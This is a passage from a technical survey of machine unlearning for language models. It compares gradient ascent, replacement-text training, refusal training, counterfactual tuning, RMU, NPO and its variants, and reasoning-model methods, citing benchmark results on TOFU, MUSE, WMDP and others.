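*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that ascent often aims at the wrong target. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of 1,000 training examples. A model retrained without them has never seen them, so it should do about as well on them as on test data. The chance that its accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy is therefore moving away from the retrained model. The argument doesn't transfer directly to a request about one person, whose records are not a random sample, but the overshoot is the same as in the Mill Road example.

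They also show that gradient difference can remove too much when the forget set and the retain set overlap. If the training data contains four identical examples and two must be removed, a retrained model would still learn from the other two. With gradient difference, the upward push from the two forgotten copies can exactly cancel the downward push from the two retained ones, as if all four had been removed. In a toy problem of this kind, the retrained model classified 11 of the 12 remaining examples correctly, while the model trained with both ascent and descent classified only 10 correctly. Further training on the retain set can't always repair this, because the model may be stuck in a worse minimum. A similar overlap would arise when removing a novel that other websites quote at length.

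In experiments with image classifiers, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most settings either changed the model very little or broke it. When the forget set was ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but choosing the right step size and stopping point required a comparison with the retrained models, which a developer wouldn't have. For logistic regression, they proved that ascent combined with descent can leave the model further from the retrained one than it was originally. Shankar and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as proof that ascent systematically fails in large neural networks. The proof of divergence concerns logistic regression, and the evidence from large networks is experimental.

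By contrast, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size unlearns examples in linear models and small two-layer networks. A single step can't diverge as repeated steps can, and the result for networks assumes that the training examples have almost nothing in common, so unlearning one hardly affects the others. Sentences in a language model's training data share words, grammar and facts, so the pessimistic results are more relevant to text, although neither set of proofs covers large language models.

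## Can the model be trained towards a replacement instead?

Gradient ascent makes a text less probable but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Researchers can instead choose a replacement and train the model towards it with ordinary gradient descent. The loss then has a minimum, which the model reaches when it produces the replacement, so training has a natural end. Researchers have used generic text, refusals, invented facts and random internal activations as replacements.

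### Generic text in place of Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They considered negating the loss (gradient ascent) but found it worked poorly. One reason is that most words in a novel have little to do with its story. If Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is", anyone who knows English and has read the start of the sentence can supply the next word. Training against that word damages the model's grasp of "my name is" rather than its knowledge of the novels.

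Gradient ascent may also replace one unwanted answer with another. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Ascent lowers the probability of "Ron" only slowly at first, and then "Hermione" becomes the most likely next word.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never seen the novels would predict for every token in them. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it by combining two methods.

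The first begins by making the problem worse. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels, along with synthetic blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This reinforced model brings up Harry Potter at the slightest cue. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing before it mentions the books. Tokens whose scores rise during this extra training are probably the ones that depend on the novels, so the method pushes them down:

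v_generic = v_baseline − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits, one for every possible next token. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula only lowers the scores of tokens that scored higher in the reinforced model than in the original. Suppose "Ron" has a score of 10 in the original model and 13 in the reinforced one, while "her" stays at 6. With α = 2, the new score for "Ron" is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, which is below the 6 for "her". Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5, which would put "Ron" at −5.

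The formula fails when the extra training only changes which of two characters' names scores higher. If the score for "Ron" falls from 10 to 9 and the score for "Hermione" rises from 9 to 11, the formula lowers "Hermione" to 5 and leaves "Ron" at 10, which makes "Ron" more probable than before. The formula also does little when a passage is full of the characters' names, because the original model already gives the answer such a high probability that further training hardly changes its scores.

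The second way uses a dictionary that pairs expressions peculiar to the novels with generic alternatives. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 of these terms from passages of the books. "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", and "Harry" became "Jon". They substituted the generic terms into the text, ran the original model on the result, and recorded its predictions. After "Jon studies", the model is more likely to predict "art" than "magic".

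The model then has to learn to make these predictions after the original text, so the name "Harry Potter" stays in the input and only what follows it changes. The aim was to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic". Swapping the names inside the model would not have been enough, because a user could make the same swap in the question and reverse it in the answer.

As a result, the training text could have Harry introduce himself as Jon. To reduce such inconsistencies, Eldan and Russinovich excluded a replaced term from the loss from its second appearance in a passage onward, and lowered the scores of replacements that had already appeared.

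To combine the two methods, they took the predictions on the translated text and used the formula to lower the scores of tokens that the reinforced model scored higher. The highest-scoring token then became the training label. In a passage where Hermione clutches at Ron, the label for "Ron" was "her" and the label for "wands" was "gaze".

The final fine-tuning took about 150 steps and reportedly about 1 GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining. The paper also describes it as half an hour on four GPUs, which would be 2 GPU-hours, but either figure is a tiny fraction of the pretraining time. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 0.22 to 0, and that of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Across seven general benchmarks, the largest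 change was a drop from 0.439 to 0.416 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and one score rose slightly.

Eldan and Russinovich also measured what they call familiarity by having GPT-4 rate the model's continuations of 300 prompts, with most weight on names and details unique to the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Only the dictionary was necessary for this drop, but achieving it without the reinforced model did more damage to the general benchmarks.

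### What the model still knew about the books

Eldan and Russinovich report a few leaks. For example, the model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. They published the model and invited others to look for more.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found traces of Harry Potter in the fine-tuned model using about a dozen simple prompts, such as one asking what a muggle is. Two of the first ten replies named the Harry Potter series, although one credited it to Terry Pratchett and the other to Michael Scott. The fine-tuning seems to have damaged some of the model's associations with the name and left others in place.

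Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the same model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's, and it stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. But the score depends on whether a model uses terms from the books, and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid those terms. On trivia questions about the novels, the model did almost as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better than the original when writing a short answer.

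Lynch and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes worked as well as they did on the original model, so the method had removed too little knowledge of the novels. It had also reduced the model's knowledge of English mythology and the production of the films, neither of which it was supposed to remove.

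Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, worked out why replacing names helps and how to do it better. The model's prediction after "Anna Berg lives at" depends on what it knows about her. A model without that knowledge should in effect average over everything that could have been true of her:

target = sum over possible facts e of p(next token | text, e) × p(e)

The original model can only predict the real facts about Anna Berg, so the method uses its predictions about other people instead. It replaces her name with each of several others, collects the predictions, changes any mention of those names back to hers, and averages the results. Eldan and Russinovich used one replacement for each term and didn't change it back, which helps explain why their model sometimes switched to another character partway through a text. Averaging over several people also reduced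 fabrication, presumably because no single wrong address ends up with a high probability.

This approach can remove facts about one person while keeping everything else in the same document. Liu and colleagues tested it on real people with Wikipedia pages and on TOFU. Without a retain set, it was competitive with other methods at forgetting, preserving other knowledge, and avoiding gibberish and made-up facts.

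### Refusals

A refusal is a simpler target. The developer writes questions about the person or book, pairs each with a reply such as "I don't know", and trains the model to minimize

refusal loss = −log p(refusal | question)

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses replies drawn at random from a pool of 100 wordings as the preferred answers in preference training, so that the model doesn't learn a single stock phrase.

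The main side effect is that the model also refuses other questions. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that refuse most questions about the retain set, and attributes this to the similarity between those questions and the ones the models were trained to refuse. "Where does Anna Berg live?" differs from "Where does Clara Holm live?" only in the name, so training a model to refuse one also makes it likely to refuse the other.

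An ordinary retain term doesn't prevent this, because it protects the probability of the original answer, which refusal training barely changes. Suppose the model gives the original answer to a retain question a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over different wordings. Training can raise the probability of a refusal to 0.5 by lowering the probability of those other wordings, while the original answer stays at 0.3. The retain loss doesn't change, but the model now refuses half the time. The proposed remedy is an extra loss that keeps refusals from displacing the answers to retain questions.

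Later results suggest that careful training can limit the problem. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model towards the answer "No idea", then tests it on questions close to the forgotten topics. Only 3.4% of 4,000 replies were refusals, and another 0.8% repeated refusal words without making sense. The rate varied from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9% for those related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

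Refusals also differ from what a retrained model would produce. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, in which a fictional author has a florist father and a game developer mother. A model retrained without that author's data invented a doctor and a military officer instead. Shkabrii and colleagues add that further training on ordinary data can undo learned refusals.

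### Invented facts

If a retrained model would make up an answer anyway, a developer could choose the made-up answer. In counterfactual tuning, the developer trains the model on false answers about the subject it should forget, or on whole passages that contain them. This method has become popular because it avoids both excessive refusals and the gibberish that gradient ascent produces.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, measured the side effects of training towards a replacement. They used RWKU, a benchmark for making a model forget 200 real public figures, and divided the accuracy lost on the retain set by the accuracy lost on the forget set. Gradient ascent lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 45.5 percentage points on the forget set and 12.8 on the retain set, a ratio of 0.28. They also measured how often each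 model avoided fabrication on HaluEval, a separate test of unrelated material.

| Training | Retain cost, Llama 3 8B | Retain cost, Mistral 7B | Avoids fabrication, Llama 3 8B | Avoids fabrication, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | not applicable | not applicable | 71% | 82% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 66% | 77% |
| Refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85% | 76% |
| Invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38% | 71% |

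Training on invented passages damaged the knowledge it was supposed to keep more than the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Two variants that use preference training with invented answers did less damage, between 0.61 and 0.92, but still more than any method without invented facts. The effect on fabrication was severe for Llama and much milder for Mistral. The apparent improvement from refusals on Llama is probably an artefact, since a model that declines to answer can score well on HaluEval without being more truthful.

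Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to contradictions between the invented passages. Many methods invent each passage independently, so the novelist Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and in London in another. When the researchers compared the gradients for pairs of passages, the directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages and almost half of pairs of invented ones.

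They then wrote a single consistent false biography for each person and generated passages only from that. Llama's accuracy on the forget set fell to 38%, compared with 49% after training on the contradictory passages. Mixing in even 10% of the contradictory passages undid this gain. But consistency didn't protect the retain set, where accuracy was about 57% with either kind of passage, down from 92% in the original model. By the same measure as before, the damage fell from about 0.80 to 0.65, still more than twice that of gradient ascent.

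Invented facts can also harm people outside the forget set. If a developer trains the model to replace Anna Berg's address with 7 Hill Street, somebody else may live there.

### Random activations instead of words

RMU changes the model's activations instead of choosing replacement words. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed RMU to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The benchmark measures such knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. For biology, the forget set was research papers related to the questions, and for cybersecurity it came from documents on GitHub. The retain set was text from Wikipedia.

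The loss has two parts:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the activation for a token in the model under training, and h₀ is the activation for the same token in the reference model. The direction u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far along u the target lies. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is then (6, 8). If a word in a virology paper produces (1, −2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 10² = 125, and training moves it towards (6, 8). A word in a Wikipedia article that starts with the same activation has zero loss as long as its activation stays at (1, −2).

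Li and colleagues compute this loss at one layer and adjust only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. They found that very large activations in early layers are hard for later layers to process. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes this as flooding the model with junk and reports that removing a single direction from the activations brings back much of the hazardous knowledge.

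RMU clearly outperformed earlier methods in the original tests. It reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions; guessing gives 25% on both. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, dropped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The three-term method of Yao and colleagues left biology at 59.5% and reduced MMLU to 44.7%. However, RMU also removed much of the model's introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, a loss that did not show up in the MMLU average.

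Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) examined this damage closely in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level questions in each field on topics close to the hazardous ones. They also tried to recover the hazardous knowledge with several attacks. The table shows their biology results for RMU, with the most successful attack in the third column.

| Model | Hazardous questions | Under the best attack | MMLU | Safe questions nearby |
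|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | not applicable | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | not applicable | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B after RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |

RMU resisted the attacks better than the four other methods Diamant and colleagues tested. On Llama, though, some of that resistance probably comes from general damage, because a model that can answer very little is also hard to attack. The Llama model that had unlearned cybersecurity scored 23% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. Poor settings may have caused some of this damage, since the researchers tuned the Llama version themselves, while for Zephyr they used weights published by RMU's developers. But even with the published weights, Zephyr lost half of its accuracy on safe questions about neighbouring areas of biology.

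Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, including in studies of data filtering, but newer methods outperform it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower accuracy on the hazardous questions and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU for two models. Shkabrii and colleagues compared their own method, PINT, with six existing ones, including RMU, in eight settings that ranged from personal information to copyrighted books. PINT trains the model so that its activations on the forget set no longer indicate which token comes next, without forcing them all to the same point. On a scale where 1 means reaching the forgetting target with no loss elsewhere, PINT averaged 0.95, and none of the others exceeded 0.90.

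One of these settings resembles a privacy request. A model learned the occupation and university major of 1,024 invented people, then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them while remembering their majors. Both methods brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing. The model still named 97% of the majors correctly after PINT, but only 19% after RMU, down from 99%. RMU still did worse than PINT when other layers and settings were tried. If RMU pushes everything about a person towards the same point, later layers can no longer distinguish between facts about that person. Removing Anna Berg's address this way could also remove her profession.

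## What do preference-based objectives change?

Preference-based objectives compare the model in training with the reference model, and most of them make smaller updates for a text as its probability falls. They come from a method for training chatbots to favour some answers over others. The best known for unlearning, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent but almost stops once an answer has become improbable. Later versions weight the updates differently across answers and words, or add a plausible answer for the model to give instead.

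### Learning from a preferred and a rejected answer

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler way to train on human judgements. Until then, developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-reward answers without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model for any given reward satisfies

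reward = b × log(p / p_ref) + a constant for the prompt

Here p is the trained model's probability for an answer, p_ref is the reference model's, and b sets how closely the model has to stay to the reference. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the constant cancels out when they are compared. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and minimize

DPO loss = −log σ(b × log(p⁺ / p⁺_ref) − b × log(p⁻ / p⁻_ref))

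The plus sign marks the preferred answer and the minus sign the rejected one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and a pair counts for less once the model ranks it correctly. This weighting seems important, because a version without it could cause the model to degenerate.

In unlearning, the rejected answer is the one the model should forget. Maini and colleagues used "I don't know" as the preferred answer on TOFU, but this can make a model refuse too often, just as ordinary refusal training can. Zhang and colleagues printed samples in which a model trained this way, even with a retain term, replied "I don't know that" when asked who the first president of the United States was.

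### Dropping the preferred answer

Zhang and colleagues removed the preferred answer from the formula, which leaves

NPO loss = (2/b) × log(1 + r), where r = (p / p_ref)ᵇ

The factor 2/b only rescales the loss. To find the gradient, suppose log p changes by a tiny amount. Then r changes by b × r times that amount, and log(1 + r) changes by 1/(1 + r) times the change in r. Multiplying these together with 2/b gives

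gradient of the NPO loss = W × gradient of log p, where W = 2r/(1 + r)

Gradient ascent has the same formula with W fixed at 1. For any single text, NPO therefore moves the weights in the same direction as ascent, and only the step size differs.

For example, suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 in the reference model, and b is 0.1. At the start p equals p_ref, so r and W are both 1. When every token's probability has fallen to 0.5, W is about 0.47. When every token's probability has fallen to 0.1, p/p_ref is (1/9)²⁰, r is (1/9)² = 1/81, and W is about 0.024, so the push is close to zero, while under plain ascent it would still be at full strength.

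How soon this happens depends on the length of the answer and on b. For a 5-token answer with the same drop per token, W is still 0.5. For the 20-token answer with b = 0.01, W is 0.78. As b approaches zero, r approaches 1 however far the probability has fallen, so W approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. A developer who sets b too low loses most of the protection.

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, whereas the loss under gradient ascent can fall indefinitely. As a text becomes very improbable, r approaches zero and so does log(1 + r). *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) contradicts this formula when it states that NPO has the same unbounded growth as ascent for such texts.

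### A slower divergence

NPO has no natural stopping point where p, the probability the model gives a forget example, matches the retrained model's. Its loss keeps shrinking as p approaches zero, so the model keeps moving, but more and more slowly. Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression that after t steps, the distance from the starting point is roughly proportional to t for gradient ascent and to log(1 + ct) for NPO, where c depends on the step size and the number of forget examples.

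Distance grows logarithmically under NPO because each update shrinks exponentially with the distance the model has already moved. If c is 1, going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by 100 for gradient ascent but by only 2 for NPO.

The theorem applies to a narrow setting. The model is a two-class classifier with no hidden layers and at least as many weights as forget examples, the examples hardly overlap, and the objective has no retain term. The theorem measures distance by how much the model's scores on the forget examples change, so it doesn't directly cover damage to anything else. It supports the explanation of why ascent collapses, but only experiments can show how NPO affects a language model.

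### The first results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments in 2024 with the same Llama 2 model and the same ten passes over the forget set as in their tests of ascent. On the 1% split, three versions of NPO reached almost perfect forget quality. On the 5% split, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold. On the 10% split, all the earlier methods, including DPO, stayed below the threshold, and only NPO with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the model's utility.

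The comparison used each method's best result during training, which favours gradient ascent more than NPO, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes instead of collapsing.

The answers were also much more readable. The model trained with NPO and a retain term named George Washington as the first president and gave the right genre for Jaime Vasquez. When asked about the parents of Ji-Yeon Park, an author it was supposed to forget, it invented a blacksmith and a midwife instead of giving the original answer, an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. But it also changed the author's name to Ji-Yeong.

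The retain term helped with both forgetting and utility. On the 10% split, Zhang and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 5. Model utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and was lower at 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the result resembles a retrained model's answer. Too large a retain weight probably leaves too little of each step for forgetting, because the optimizer they used, AdamW, largely ignores the gradient's overall size.

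The best retain weight depended on the size of the forget set. With the default weight, NPO passed the threshold when the model had to forget 20% or 30% of the authors, but its forget quality was only about 0.001 at 50%. Raising the weight to 5 at 50% and to 12 at 90% brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls NPO a widely used baseline, but NPO's scores vary a lot between papers. On TOFU's 5% split with Llama 2 7B, one team measured a forget quality of 0.79 and another measured 0.24. Both scores are above the threshold, but the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods.

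### Removing the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO's reference model causes problems, because NPO measures how far an answer's probability has fallen when it should consider the final probability. Suppose the tokens of one answer start at 0.9 and those of an equally long answer start at 0.3. NPO weakens its push to lower them equally once both have fallen by a factor of 9, to 0.1 and 0.033. The second answer may not have needed such a drop, since a retrained model might also give its tokens a probability of 0.3.

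The weighting also has little effect at the start, because the model in training begins as a copy of the reference model. W is therefore close to 1 for every answer, and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. In Fan and colleagues' tests, utility dropped sharply in these early passes. Forgetting was also uneven, with a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on the answers the model had memorized most strongly.

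Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for length:

SimNPO loss = (2/b) × log(1 + q), where q = p^(b/n)

Here n is the number of tokens. Since p^(1/n) is the geometric average of the token probabilities, q depends on how probable a typical token is now. The weight on the gradient of log p becomes

(1/n) × 2q/(1 + q)

With b = 2, the second factor starts at about 0.90 for the answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.9 and 0.17 for the answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.3, so the strongly memorized answer gets more of the push from the first step. Dividing by n stops long answers from dominating just because they contain more tokens.

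On TOFU's 5% split, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. The improvement is small, since both methods are far above the forget-quality threshold. The benefit was clearer on the books task of MUSE, where the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels. SimNPO scored 48.3 on knowledge the model was supposed to retain, about twice NPO's 23.7 but well below the retrained model's 74.5.

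On the news task, both methods left too much knowledge of the forgotten articles in the model. The score for answering questions about those articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9 with NPO, and to 44.8 with SimNPO, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model. NPO reduced verbatim recall of the articles from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the retrained model's 20.8, so it made the wording improbable without removing most of the facts.

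Researchers disagree about how well SimNPO preserves a model's utility. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods on ten measures and ranked SimNPO first, though they caution that the ranking procedure has limitations. They also note that TOFU and MUSE used different formulations of NPO, which makes published scores harder to compare. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that SimNPO lowered utility severely even with a retain term. It attributes this to the lack of a reference model, without which nothing in the forget loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

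Preference-based weighting evidently doesn't protect general knowledge in every setting. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 58.5 to 49.5. NPO lowered it to 43.7, hardly better than gradient difference at 42.6, while RMU lowered it only to 57.5.

### Giving the model a plausible answer

NPO trains the model away from an answer without showing it a replacement. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) found that the model then often produces nonsense or an answer about someone with a different name. TOFU's scores don't measure this, because forget quality uses the probabilities of prepared answers and model utility covers only material outside the forget set.

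AltPO puts a preferred answer back into DPO. It prompts the model with a question from the forget set and its real answer to write a plausible alternative with different facts. It generates five alternatives per question, then trains the model to favour these over the real answer, with a retain term for everything else. For a question about where Anna Berg lives, the alternatives might be five other addresses. Using several reduces the risk that the model learns to state one false address with confidence.

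To measure what TOFU misses, they had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer about a forgotten author made sense and fitted the question. These are their results on the 10% split with Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
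| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO does well on the two standard scores, but one table in the paper shows that only a fifth of its answers about forgotten authors are sensible. Another table gives 0.52 instead of 0.20, so the size of the gap between NPO and AltPO is uncertain. AltPO scores higher with either figure, but it falls short of 1 because it slightly altered some names.

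Mekala and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. Training towards the alternatives without pushing the real answer down left forget quality at about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the model still favoured the real answer. Combining the alternatives with plain gradient ascent instead of the DPO formula raised it to 0.14, but fewer than half the answers were sensible. With the full method, forget quality was 0.06 for one alternative per question, 0.74 for five and 0.25 for ten.

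The results were about as good when a base model that had never been trained on TOFU, rather than the original model, wrote the alternatives. This could be useful if the original model tends to repeat the real facts.

AltPO works on facts written as questions and answers, so removing a novel would need a different procedure. AltPO also trains the model on invented facts, so it may have the side effects that Ye and colleagues found in other training of this kind.

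### Choosing which words to forget

*CALIBURN* (2026) points out that NPO and SimNPO weight each answer as a whole, so neither can treat the words within it differently. In the TOFU sentence "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", only the place is specific to him. Training that also lowers the probability of "was born in" damages the model's ordinary English.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports that NPO, apparently without a retain term, reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11 on TOFU's 5% split. The researchers then had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, because the model also got worse at predicting the unmarked words. Adding ordinary training on the unmarked words slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

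They trace the remaining damage to how probabilities work. A model can make "Kuwait" less probable by lowering its score or by raising the scores of unrelated tokens. NPO rewards either, and raising other scores distorts predictions elsewhere. Their method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), therefore acts on the scores themselves:

forget loss = −(2/b) × log σ(b × average of (z_ref − z))

Here z is the score of an unwanted token in the current model, and z_ref is its score in the reference model. A second term trains the model to keep predicting the general words. A model could satisfy the forget loss by lowering every token's score equally, which wouldn't change the probabilities, but TPO did change them in practice. On TOFU's 10% split, it reached a forget quality above 0.9 and kept about 70% utility.

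TPO did less well on the MUSE news task. With a retain term, it came closest to the retrained model on a test of whether an attacker could tell that the articles to be forgotten had been in the training data. But it scored 54.7 on questions about those articles, much closer to the original model's 63.7 than to the retrained model's 31.7.

Other recent methods choose the words in different ways. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a scorer that shifts the push in DPO or NPO towards the tokens that matter most, without changing its average size. Weighted gradient ascent, which *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes, reduces the push on each token according to that token's current probability. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the preference at the token level instead of to whole answers.

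A token's position can matter too. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies SimNPO to flattering answers, many of which open with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right!" The opening dominated the gradient, so the model could lower its loss by dropping the phrase and still be just as sycophantic. The proposed fix weights tokens by position. The study doesn't cover private data, but a similar problem could arise if every answer in a forget set began with the same words.

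### Models that reason in writing

Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model might refuse to give Anna Berg's address after writing it several times in its reasoning. Using a prompt to make a model forget has the same problem. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a reasoning model told to forget Stephen King discussed him in its reasoning before giving an evasive answer.

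*R-TOFU* (2025) adds reasoning to TOFU's questions and scores the reasoning separately from the answer. It finds knowledge in the reasoning that tests of the final answer miss. It also introduces Reasoned IDK, which trains the model to reason coherently and conclude with "I don't know". Changing how the model generates text, such as by making it reason less or not at all, could still bring back forgotten content.

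*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) uses invented answers instead of refusals. The model first writes a false answer to each forget question, then works backwards to write reasoning that leads to it. After some ordinary training on these examples, preference training begins. In each round, the current model answers the forget questions again, and its new reasoning and answers become the rejected examples. The training can then target what the model still reveals, rather than what it revealed at the start. The loss is a form of DPO that, like SimNPO, uses no reference model and adjusts for length.

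Li and colleagues tested this on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, using 260 questions about private details of public figures that the model had already learned. The model had to forget the answers to half the questions. A language model judged the answers and scored how much the reasoning leaked. The table includes R²MU, an extension of RMU that also pushes the activations for the reasoning towards a random direction.

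| Method | Correct on forgotten questions | Leak score for reasoning | Correct on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| NPO | 37% | no reasoning left | 23% |
| Refusals in the answer only | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| Reasoned IDK | 55% | 0.53 | 50% |
| R²MU | 35% | 0.45 | 70% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

NPO destroyed the model's written reasoning and most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Training the model to refuse only in its final answer hid almost everything there but left most of the leakage in its reasoning. CiPO had the best balance, and results on a second model were similar. But Li and colleagues' claim that CiPO removes the knowledge completely is too strong, since the model still correctly answered about a third of the questions on what it was supposed to forget.

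They also tested the methods on R-TOFU's invented authors. With 10% of the authors to forget, NPO lowered model utility from 0.72 to 0.63, but the resulting model solved none of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 62% for the original model and 59% for the CiPO model. TOFU's utility score did not reflect this loss. The comparison may be unfair to NPO, because every method except CiPO and R²MU scored zero on GSM8K wherever it was tested, which could point to poor training settings. But NPO also damaged reasoning in the test on real people, which suggests that settings on R-TOFU are not the whole explanation.

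## Why did fine-tuning become the default?

Researchers favour fine-tuning mainly because it takes little compute and works on a finished model with ordinary training code. Model editing, which computes a change to selected weights to alter particular facts, has most of the same advantages. Unlearning researchers seldom test it, though, so habit probably explains part of fine-tuning's popularity.

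### How common it is in research

In their 2026 survey, Shankar and colleagues write that gradient-based methods "have come to dominate the field". Qiu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers, describe adjusting a trained model's weights as the main approach. Their table of methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompts and output filters, has only 12 entries. Both descriptions are expert judgements rather than measured shares, since many of the papers Qiu and colleagues reviewed are about benchmarks or other topics. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to August 2026 but gives no screening counts from which to calculate a percentage. Six of the seven representative methods it compares need access to the weights.

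*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in removing sensitive content from language models. The organizers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, to memorize 1,387 documents. These were invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants had to make the models forget roughly half of the documents and remember the rest.

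The organizers of SemEval-2025 Task 4 received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams, or 26 according to *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a paper by the runners-up. The organizers describe 18 systems, all of which changed the model's weights. Nearly all did so by further training, mostly with variants of gradient difference, a KL penalty or NPO. One exception, *Lacuna Inc.*, combined an influence-based update with training. Nobody entered a standard editing method, a prompt or a filter.

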